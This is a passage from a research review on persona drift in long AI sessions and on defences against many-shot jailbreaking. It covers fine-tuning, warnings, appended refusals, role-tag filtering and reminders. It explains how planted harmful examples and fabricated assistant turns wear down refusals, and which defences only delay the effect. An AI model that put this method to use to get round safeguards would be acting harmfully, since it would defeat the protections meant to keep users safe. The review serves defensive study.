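The researchers don't establish why compaction didn't appear to reverse the drift, but their other results suggest two possible reasons. Shuffled text from the same session and text from unrelated sessions shifted the model about as much as the original, so the drift doesn't depend on particular replies that a summary would delete. Compaction could also have restored the default manner briefly without the measurements showing it. In the 9,643-step session, the researchers took their next measurement 100 steps after each compaction, while Haiku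 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 needed no more than 25 steps to drift at the start.

The size of the gap also depends on which judge scores the answers. For Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.165 with the main judge, but it ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judges from different model families, with a consensus of 0.037, so it is unclear whether this model drifts at all. The ranking of models was more stable, and every judge gave Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 larger gaps than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Newer models don't consistently drift less. Among models tested in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

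### A reminder of 78 tokens

Ding and colleagues also tested whether a short exchange could undo the drift. One message is a reminder that the model is an AI assistant with no tastes of its own, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. Another is a request for a bare command, with an example. A scripted acknowledgement from the assistant follows each message. The whole exchange takes about 78 tokens.

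After this reminder, nearly all the models scored close to 3. The table compares the reminder with other insertions, tested on Sonnet 5 in ten of the sessions.

| What the researchers inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Exchanges of the same shape on unrelated subjects | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| The 78-token reminder | 2.91 |
| The same instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

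An exchange about converting units or writing headings raised the score by about 0.4, so part of the effect comes from interrupting the session with any short, orderly task. The reminder's content accounts for most of the rest. Sonnet 4.5 still gave the highest-scoring answer to all five questions after 20 further exchanges, and Sonnet 5 stayed near the top of the scale 100 messages later.

The scores are weaker evidence of a restored persona than they appear, because the reminder tells the model to disclaim personal tastes and the judge rewards answers that do. A high score may only mean that the model followed a recent instruction. The reminder also raised scores to the top of the scale for models that had barely drifted, so its effect isn't specific to drift.

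### Returning to the default

Long sessions also tend to weaken a persona that a developer has assigned, moving the model back toward its default behaviour. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a test in which three models were told to be sarcastic or cold and then talked for 100 turns. The sarcastic persona became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold one became warmer in all three. Both personas moved closer to how the same model behaved without an assigned persona.

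*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes similar results, including those of Li and colleagues (2024), who found that models began to depart from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and colleagues suggested that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows.

An agent can lose an assigned persona much faster if the system prompt no longer includes it. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as somebody else after a series of automated check-ins. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetition had worn the persona away. But this never happened in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation.

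The cause was a software fault that dropped the persona from the system prompt after the first turn, although the conversation history remained. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of 20 sessions that kept the persona. All ten sessions with one automated check-in failed, as did all ten with fifteen.

The conversation history still had some influence. None of 20 sessions lost the persona when the system prompt was missing after a conversation with a person in which Paul came up often. Restoring the system prompt brought Paul back in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

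A normal conversation could also hide the change. In 13 of 37 affected sessions, the agent resumed an ordinary conversation after the user contradicted it. In a larger follow-up, he asked agents that had apparently recovered whom he was talking to. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and the other 17 answered as Claude. All 17 agents that had kept the persona in their system prompt answered as Paul. These results come from one model in one software setup, and the automated check-ins differed from the human conversation in content as well as in who sent them. The system prompt that remained also belonged to the underlying Claude software, which may have favoured the Claude identity.

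### Two models left to talk

Agents increasingly exchange messages with other models without a human user. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model, and tracked the embeddings of their replies. When models debated copies of themselves, different models' replies started close together, then moved apart until each model reached its own characteristic region. Ko and Geiping compare these regions to attractors, states into which a system tends to settle. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, and so did conversations in which neither side had a position to defend.

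Their numerical test is weaker evidence of separation than these observations. They divide the average squared distance from a model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model by the first model's own spread, and take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the ratio can't fall below 1, because the distance already includes that spread. Two identical clusters would score 2, and four of the eight models score below 2.

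When different models debated, their endpoints moved 24 percent closer together on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. These changes were in manner, while the models' stances on the topics followed no single pattern. When the models weren't assigned sides, each settled at its own level of support and did not become steadily more extreme.

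Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier finding by Anthropic. In more than 90 percent of its conversations with itself, Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. Nobody pressed the models towards this state, so if a model behaves strangely after many turns, that does not by itself show that someone led it to do so.

### Comparing these shifts with many-shot effects

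The table compares these results with the many-shot trait experiments of Anil and colleagues.

| What fills the context | Direction | What changes | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 128 answers showing a trait | Away from the default | Stated values | Nearly every yes/no answer |
| Therapy or philosophy talk | Away from the default | Activations, and advice in some cases | Position on the axis, with no natural unit |
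| A long coding session | Away from the default | Manner and expressed tastes | Median of 0.43 points out of 3 |
| 100 turns with an assigned manner | Back to the default | Manner | Shrinking distance from the default |
| An agent's history after its persona leaves the system prompt | Back to the default | Whom the agent says it is | 1 of 18 agents kept the persona, against 17 of 17 |

Many-shot examples move a model towards whatever the examples show, so a researcher can choose the direction, but ordinary sessions have no such target. The therapy and coding results show that the default assistant can shift without an adversary. They show little about stated values, because none of these long-session studies included the psychopathy or Machiavellianism questionnaires. A model that names a favourite programming language may still reject every callous statement in them.

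The sizes don't convert into one another either. A yes/no questionnaire gives a share of answers. A fall of 0.43 points on a judge's scale could mean that every answer became slightly less assistant-like, or that one answer in seven went from 3 to 0. A distance on the Assistant Axis describes the network's state, not its reply.

The two main studies seem to disagree about whether coding shifts a model's persona. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the assistant, measuring activations while the models answered coding questions. Ding and colleagues found a shift when they interrupted the coding with a personal question. Both results could be right, since the latest message largely determines a model's position on the axis.

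A direct test also suggests that the two measures track different things. When Ding and colleagues pushed the activations of a drifted Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis, the model's position recovered but the judge's score fell by 0.24. However, they pushed at only one layer, and activation capping needed several layers to have a useful effect.

The timing also differs from many-shot conditioning, where harmful answers became common only after dozens of examples. Most of the drift in the coding sessions appeared within 25 steps. Under the Bayesian account, this could happen if later steps repeated what the early ones had already shown about the speaker. The model might also be answering casually because someone asked a casual question in the middle of work.

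A researcher who compares a persuaded model only with a fresh chat could therefore mistake this early drift for an effect of persuasion. Copying a session at a chosen point allows a better comparison, because the researcher can add any question to the copy. Adding the trait questionnaires to copies of the coding sessions, and to filler of the same length, would show how far the model's stated values move when nobody is trying to change them.

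## Defences and what each does to the curve

To keep a model in its default persona whatever text comes before a question, developers can train it further, adjust its activations while it runs, or change the text that reaches it. We can compare these defences by using the power law to calculate the number of shots needed to lower the NLL of an unwanted answer to a target t. When the floor K is zero, that number is (C/t)^(1/α).

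In the invented example with C = 8 and α = 0.5, doubling the intercept raised the number of examples needed from 64 to 256, and halving the slope instead raised it to 4,096. A filter that deletes half the examples only doubles the number needed, from 64 to 128.

Lowering the slope α offsets longer contexts much more effectively than raising C. Context windows have grown roughly 250-fold since GPT-3.5 Turbo. With α at 0.5, a developer would have to multiply C by the square root of 250, or about 16, to keep a full window from having more effect than before. In the invented example, this would raise C to about 126 and make the probability after a single example roughly one in 10^55. Lowering α to about 0.21 would offset the growth of a full window equally well, with no change to C.

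Developers could also limit the length of the context window. Anil and colleagues call this the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but they would rather not take long inputs away from users. The limit would also have to be very low to keep a model from becoming rude, because the eight or so short exchanges that made Claude 2.0 rude take up less than a thousand tokens.

### Training that raises the intercept

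Anil and colleagues first tested whether more of the usual post-training would help. They measured a model's NLL curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning and during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. The intercept rose as training went on, so insults and harmful answers became less likely when the prompt had few examples. But the slope did not fall, so adding examples still made the unwanted answers more likely.

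Part of the rise in the intercept could have been an artefact. Reinforcement learning can make a model concentrate its probability more sharply on its most likely tokens, and this alone would raise the NLL of any unusual answer. The researchers checked this by recomputing the insult curve at six temperatures, since temperature controls the sharpness. The best temperature lowered the intercept only a little compared with its rise during training, so most of the rise was real.

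They then trained directly against many-shot prompts. The training prompts held 1 to 10 shots and covered all eight combinations of harmless and harmful example questions, example answers and final questions, always with a harmless final answer. After supervised training on up to about a billion tokens of this data, the researchers tested the model with 1 to 30 shots. Harmful answers were less likely at the start of the curve, but with harmful examples in the prompt, their probability rose with nearly the same slope as before. The floor K didn't shift noticeably either.

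By contrast, the curve for harmless answers became flat after enough training, so more harmless examples no longer made a harmless answer more likely. Anil and colleagues think the model had already learned what such answers look like.

The reinforcement learning experiment used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced its harmlessness training prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. The model still answered some of these harmfully, and the scoring system penalised those answers. Again the intercept rose and the slope stayed the same. Changing the share of many-shot prompts, up to half of the total, made no qualitative difference.

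In a summary on Anthropic's website, Anil and colleagues write that such training "merely delayed" the effect. In their paper, they say that a higher intercept might still be enough for a product with a fixed context window, though they doubt that it will last. Arora and colleagues found that examples brought back behaviour that training had suppressed, and they take this as a sign that post-training does little to make models safer.

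Steering a model's activations away from a trait, as Bigelow and colleagues did, has a similar effect to raising the intercept, since it then takes more examples to shift the persona by the same amount.

### Training that flattens the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery reached a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned every layer of the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts containing 8 to 65 insulting replies, or 8 to 49 harmful answers from the first of their three collections of harmful requests. Each of these prompts ended with an appropriate reply, and the model learned only from that reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

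Half of the many-shot prompts used the model's real role tags for the fabricated history. The other half put the whole dialogue in one user message with improvised labels, as might happen if a company stripped the real tags from users' text.

The table shows the measured slopes. A negative slope means the unwanted answer becomes more likely as shots are added. The published numbers are consistent with each other if each slope is the change in the logarithm of the per-token NLL each time the number of shots doubles. The margins of error are 0.001 or 0.002.

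| Test set | Original model, tags stripped | Fine-tuned model, real tags | Fine-tuned model, tags stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |
| Harmful requests, first collection | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second collection | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third collection | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |

Fine-tuning removed the downward slope on three of the four sets. Training did not include the second and third sets, so the improvement carried over to harmful requests from other sources. A slope remained on the first set, which is surprising because training covered it. This set also had the steepest slope before fine-tuning.

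The intercepts hardly moved. On insults, for example, the intercept was 0.37 for the original model with stripped tags and 0.35 for the fine-tuned model with real tags. Anil and colleagues found the reverse, with the intercept rising and the slope staying the same.

The model's actual replies also improved after fine-tuning. At the longest prompts, the judges found 0 to 4 percent of them inappropriate, down from 21 to 97 percent.

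### Why the two studies disagree

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Shots in training prompts | 1–10 | 8–65 (insults), 8–49 (harmful requests) |
| Most shots in the test | 30 | 48 |
| How they calculate the NLL | Summed over the whole answer | Averaged per token |
| Effect of training | Higher intercept, same slope | Similar intercept, flatter slope |

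The most obvious difference is the range of the tests. Anil and colleagues tested the model on prompts three times as long as any in its training, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within their training range. A model may learn to resist prompts of familiar lengths but not longer ones. If that were the whole explanation, though, the Claude curve should have been flat up to 10 shots and fallen only after that. Anil and colleagues describe no such bend, and they report that training barely changed the slope.

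The amount of training can't explain the gap either. Four thousand examples of up to 8,192 tokens each total at most 33 million tokens, a small fraction of the billion or so used on the Claude model.

Ackerman and Panickssery believe that their improvised labels helped the fine-tuned model generalise, and write that without such examples it does not generalise beyond its training set. Varied labels could teach a model to recognise an invented dialogue from its content instead of its format. This explanation fits the results on the collections new to the model. It less clearly explains the Claude results, because a slope can stay the same even when the test prompts look like the training prompts.

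Both ways of calculating the NLL give the same α for answers of equal length, so the choice between them is a smaller problem than the straight lines that Ackerman and Panickssery fitted. These lines flatten when α falls but also when the floor K rises, so the results don't show which of the two changed. This may not matter for safety, since either change helps. But neither change can produce the small upward slopes in the table. There, the harmful examples made a harmful answer slightly less likely, perhaps because the fine-tuned model had learned to refuse after a run of them.

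Model size could matter too, because larger models seem to learn faster from examples and an 8-billion-parameter model may be easier to protect. Nobody appears to have repeated the fine-tuning experiment on a model of the size that companies now offer.

The fine-tuned model's behaviour with more than 48 shots is also uncertain. Ackerman and Panickssery stopped there because they thought the model's context window was 8,192 tokens. Llama 3.1 can actually handle up to 128,000 tokens, so they could have run the same test with several hundred shots.

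The model's actual window of 128,000 tokens changes the conclusion for the first collection. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the original model began to give harmful answers when the NLL per token fell to about 1. From the remaining slope, they projected that the fine-tuned model would reach that level at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They found this reassuring because it was four times what they thought the window could hold, but it is only a quarter of the actual window. The projection is also very sensitive to the slope. With an intercept of 0.10, a slope of −0.013 gives about 200 shots and a slope of −0.011 gives about 550. Either number of shots would fit in the window, so fine-tuning may only have delayed the effect on this set, as it did for the Claude model.

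### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

A developer can also add text to each prompt without changing the model. Anil and colleagues compared two additions on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and between 8 and 205 harmful examples. In one version, they put 20 harmful questions with refusals before the examples. They collected these refusals from Claude 2.0 and checked them by hand. In the other, they put a warning paragraph before the examples and a one-sentence reminder after the final question. In the warning, they wrote that the question might be an attempt to trick the model, that the model was free to refuse, and that the question might also be harmless.

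With 205 examples and no defence, the model gave harmful answers to 61 percent of the questions. The refusals lowered this to 54 percent and the warning to 2 percent. The results were similar with fewer examples. According to the main text, these figures cover only questions about deception, but according to an appendix, the questions came from every topic. The appendix is more plausible, because 61 percent is close to the average of the four topics in the earlier results (59 percent) and well below the rate for deception (73 percent).

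The refusals probably had so little effect because the harmful examples outnumbered them ten to one. If the model weighed all examples equally, refusals would make up only 9 percent of the evidence. They also came first, which would weaken their influence further if later examples count more. Anil and colleagues note that more refusals might help, but that a defence is impractical if a developer has to scale it to the length of each attack.

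The warning divided the odds of a harmful answer by about 77, whereas the refusals divided them by about 1.3. A warning is an instruction, so its effect may not depend on the number of examples. The researchers used both halves of the warning together, so the results don't show whether the opening paragraph or the closing sentence had more effect. They also measured only how often the model gave harmful answers, so it isn't clear whether the warning changed the slope or only shifted the curve by a fixed amount. If the shift was fixed, enough examples would overcome it, though there was no sign of that up to 205 examples.

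Newer work supports the idea that text after the question has more influence than text before the examples. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed example, a harmful question with a refusal, after the user's final question. They report that this substantially reduced the success of many-shot prompts and three other attacks that rely on context, in tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

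Chen and colleagues chose this defence because of how harmful examples changed the model's activations. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples before one harmful question and projected the activations for that question onto two directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With one example, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts. They moved steadily away as the number grew, and at 16 examples they lay on the harmless side. In this account, the model stops refusing because it no longer represents the question as harmful.

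To explain the movement in activations, Chen and colleagues argue that reading examples has nearly the same effect as fine-tuning on them. A refusal would then act as a small training step in the opposite direction, and one refusal could cancel many harmful examples because safety training has made the model respond strongly to refusals. The measurements are more convincing than this theory. In their formula, the movement depends on the average effect of the examples, which doesn't grow as more examples of the same kind are added, but the measured movement did grow. The theory also assumes that the refusal changes the activations at the question. Models of this kind read from left to right, so text after the question can only affect what the model computes later, just before it answers. A simpler explanation is that the refusal works because it is the last thing the model reads.

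### Filtering role tags

A company that runs a chat model can strip role tags from user input, so that a pasted dialogue no longer looks like a real conversation. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this defence on its own. On the three collections of harmful requests, it cut the original model's rate of inappropriate replies at the longest prompts from between 21 and 46 percent to 1 percent or less. It helped much less on insults, where the judges still found 54 and 73 percent of replies inappropriate. With four shots, it made no clear difference on insults.

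Filtering's success on harmful requests may be specific to small models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 8B resisted partly because it couldn't make sense of unfamiliar labels, and they expect filtering to help less in larger models. Anil and colleagues' results from changing the labels on Claude 2.0 are consistent with this. In a capable model, filtering tags seems to barely change the slope and could even lower the intercept.

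Filtering affects only text that users type. Developers can apparently still write assistant turns in 2026, since Anthropic's documentation allows it and Liu and colleagues did it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1. Developers also use this feature to resume or edit saved conversations, so a company that removed it would have to store every conversation itself or find a way to check that the model wrote each turn.

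### Reminding a model of its persona

Reminders can also counter the slower drift in long conversations without planted examples. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports a September 2026 comparison of what such a reminder should contain and when it should come. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) each played a student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend, played by DeepSeek, about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations ran for 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, all four models rated the student's symptoms in those turns on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 54.

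Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most of the assigned behaviour had disappeared by the end. The table shows the effect of each kind of reminder. The last column gives the reduction in the score's rate of decline after the eighth turn, when the reminders began. This rate is unrelated to the power-law exponent.

| Reminder | Timing | Average final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
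|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences asking the model to remember its persona | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| The same two sentences | After measured drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| The full persona description again | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| The full description again | After measured drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instructions about the behaviour that had drifted | After measured drift | 18.9 | 87% |

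On the fixed schedule, the model received a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. In the other conditions, it received one whenever the score had moved at least 4.3 points from its first value. The researchers found no evidence that waiting for measured drift worked better overall. Drift also crossed the threshold so often that a typical conversation received four or five standard reminders instead of three.

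The content of the reminder mattered more. Repeating the full description slowed the decline somewhat more than repeating the two-sentence version, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately. Instructions tailored to the current conversation had the largest effect. To write them, a separate model read the last four turns, compared the current score on each questionnaire item with its first value, and described in two to four sentences what the student should show more or less of.

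The 87 percent figure calls for some caution. The same questionnaire items guided the corrections and produced the final score, so the student may have learned to display those symptoms without becoming more faithful to the persona in other ways. In addition, the target was the student's own early behaviour, which may not have portrayed the persona well. The researchers treat the result as exploratory because this condition differed from the others in several ways at once.

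None of the reminders stopped the drift, perhaps partly because the software removed each one after a single reply. In the fixed-schedule conditions, the score fell by about 5 points on average over stretches without a reminder and hardly changed over stretches that included one. The longer-lasting 78-token reminder that Ding and colleagues tested stayed in the conversation. It was also easier to follow, because it told the model to return to its default persona, whereas the other reminders were meant to keep the model in a student persona, away from that default.

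These reminders have not been tried against a long run of planted examples. Neither has Lu and colleagues' activation capping, so its effect on the slope of a many-shot curve is unknown.

### What users lose

Language models are useful partly because they learn from examples, so a company can teach one its house style with a few dozen sample replies. If many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanism, as Anil and colleagues suspect, a defence that lowers the slope for harmful answers could also make a model worse at learning from harmless examples.

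The simplest defences have been tested least for their effects on harmless use. Anil and colleagues didn't measure how the warning changed Claude 2.0's answers to harmless questions, and said that somebody should do so before relying on it. On Anthropic's website, they attribute the 2 percent result to a method that classifies a prompt and then modifies it. If a classifier chose which prompts received the warning, most users would never be affected, but the classifier would have to distinguish a run of harmful examples from a long run of legitimate ones. Chen and colleagues did test their appended refusal on mathematics, general knowledge, long documents and harmless requests that sound harmful, and report that the models kept their abilities.

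Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether their fine-tuned model was too cautious, using 200 requests that a model should refuse and 200 harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. The fine-tuned model refused fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and at least as many of the harmful ones. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

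With anywhere from 1 to 64 examples, the model also learned the unstated odd-and-even rule from rows of digits as well as it had before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can flatten the slope for harmful answers without destroying the ability to learn from examples in general. But the training had included number puzzles to protect that ability, and a rule about digits is very different from a tone of voice. The test doesn't show whether the model would still answer gruffly after four gruff replies about a harbour town. A model that has learned to disregard insulting replies might also pay less attention to brusque ones.

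One result suggests that the training that protected the default assistant from other personas also changed its manner a little. In long, harmless conversations, judges found both models' replies acceptable when they saw them one at a time. When they compared the replies side by side, they chose the original model's as more appropriate 52 to 59 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18 to 23 percent, and were undecided in the rest. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, which are habits that Llama had acquired in its original post-training. Ackerman and Panickssery expect the difference to shrink if developers mix a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations into the training.
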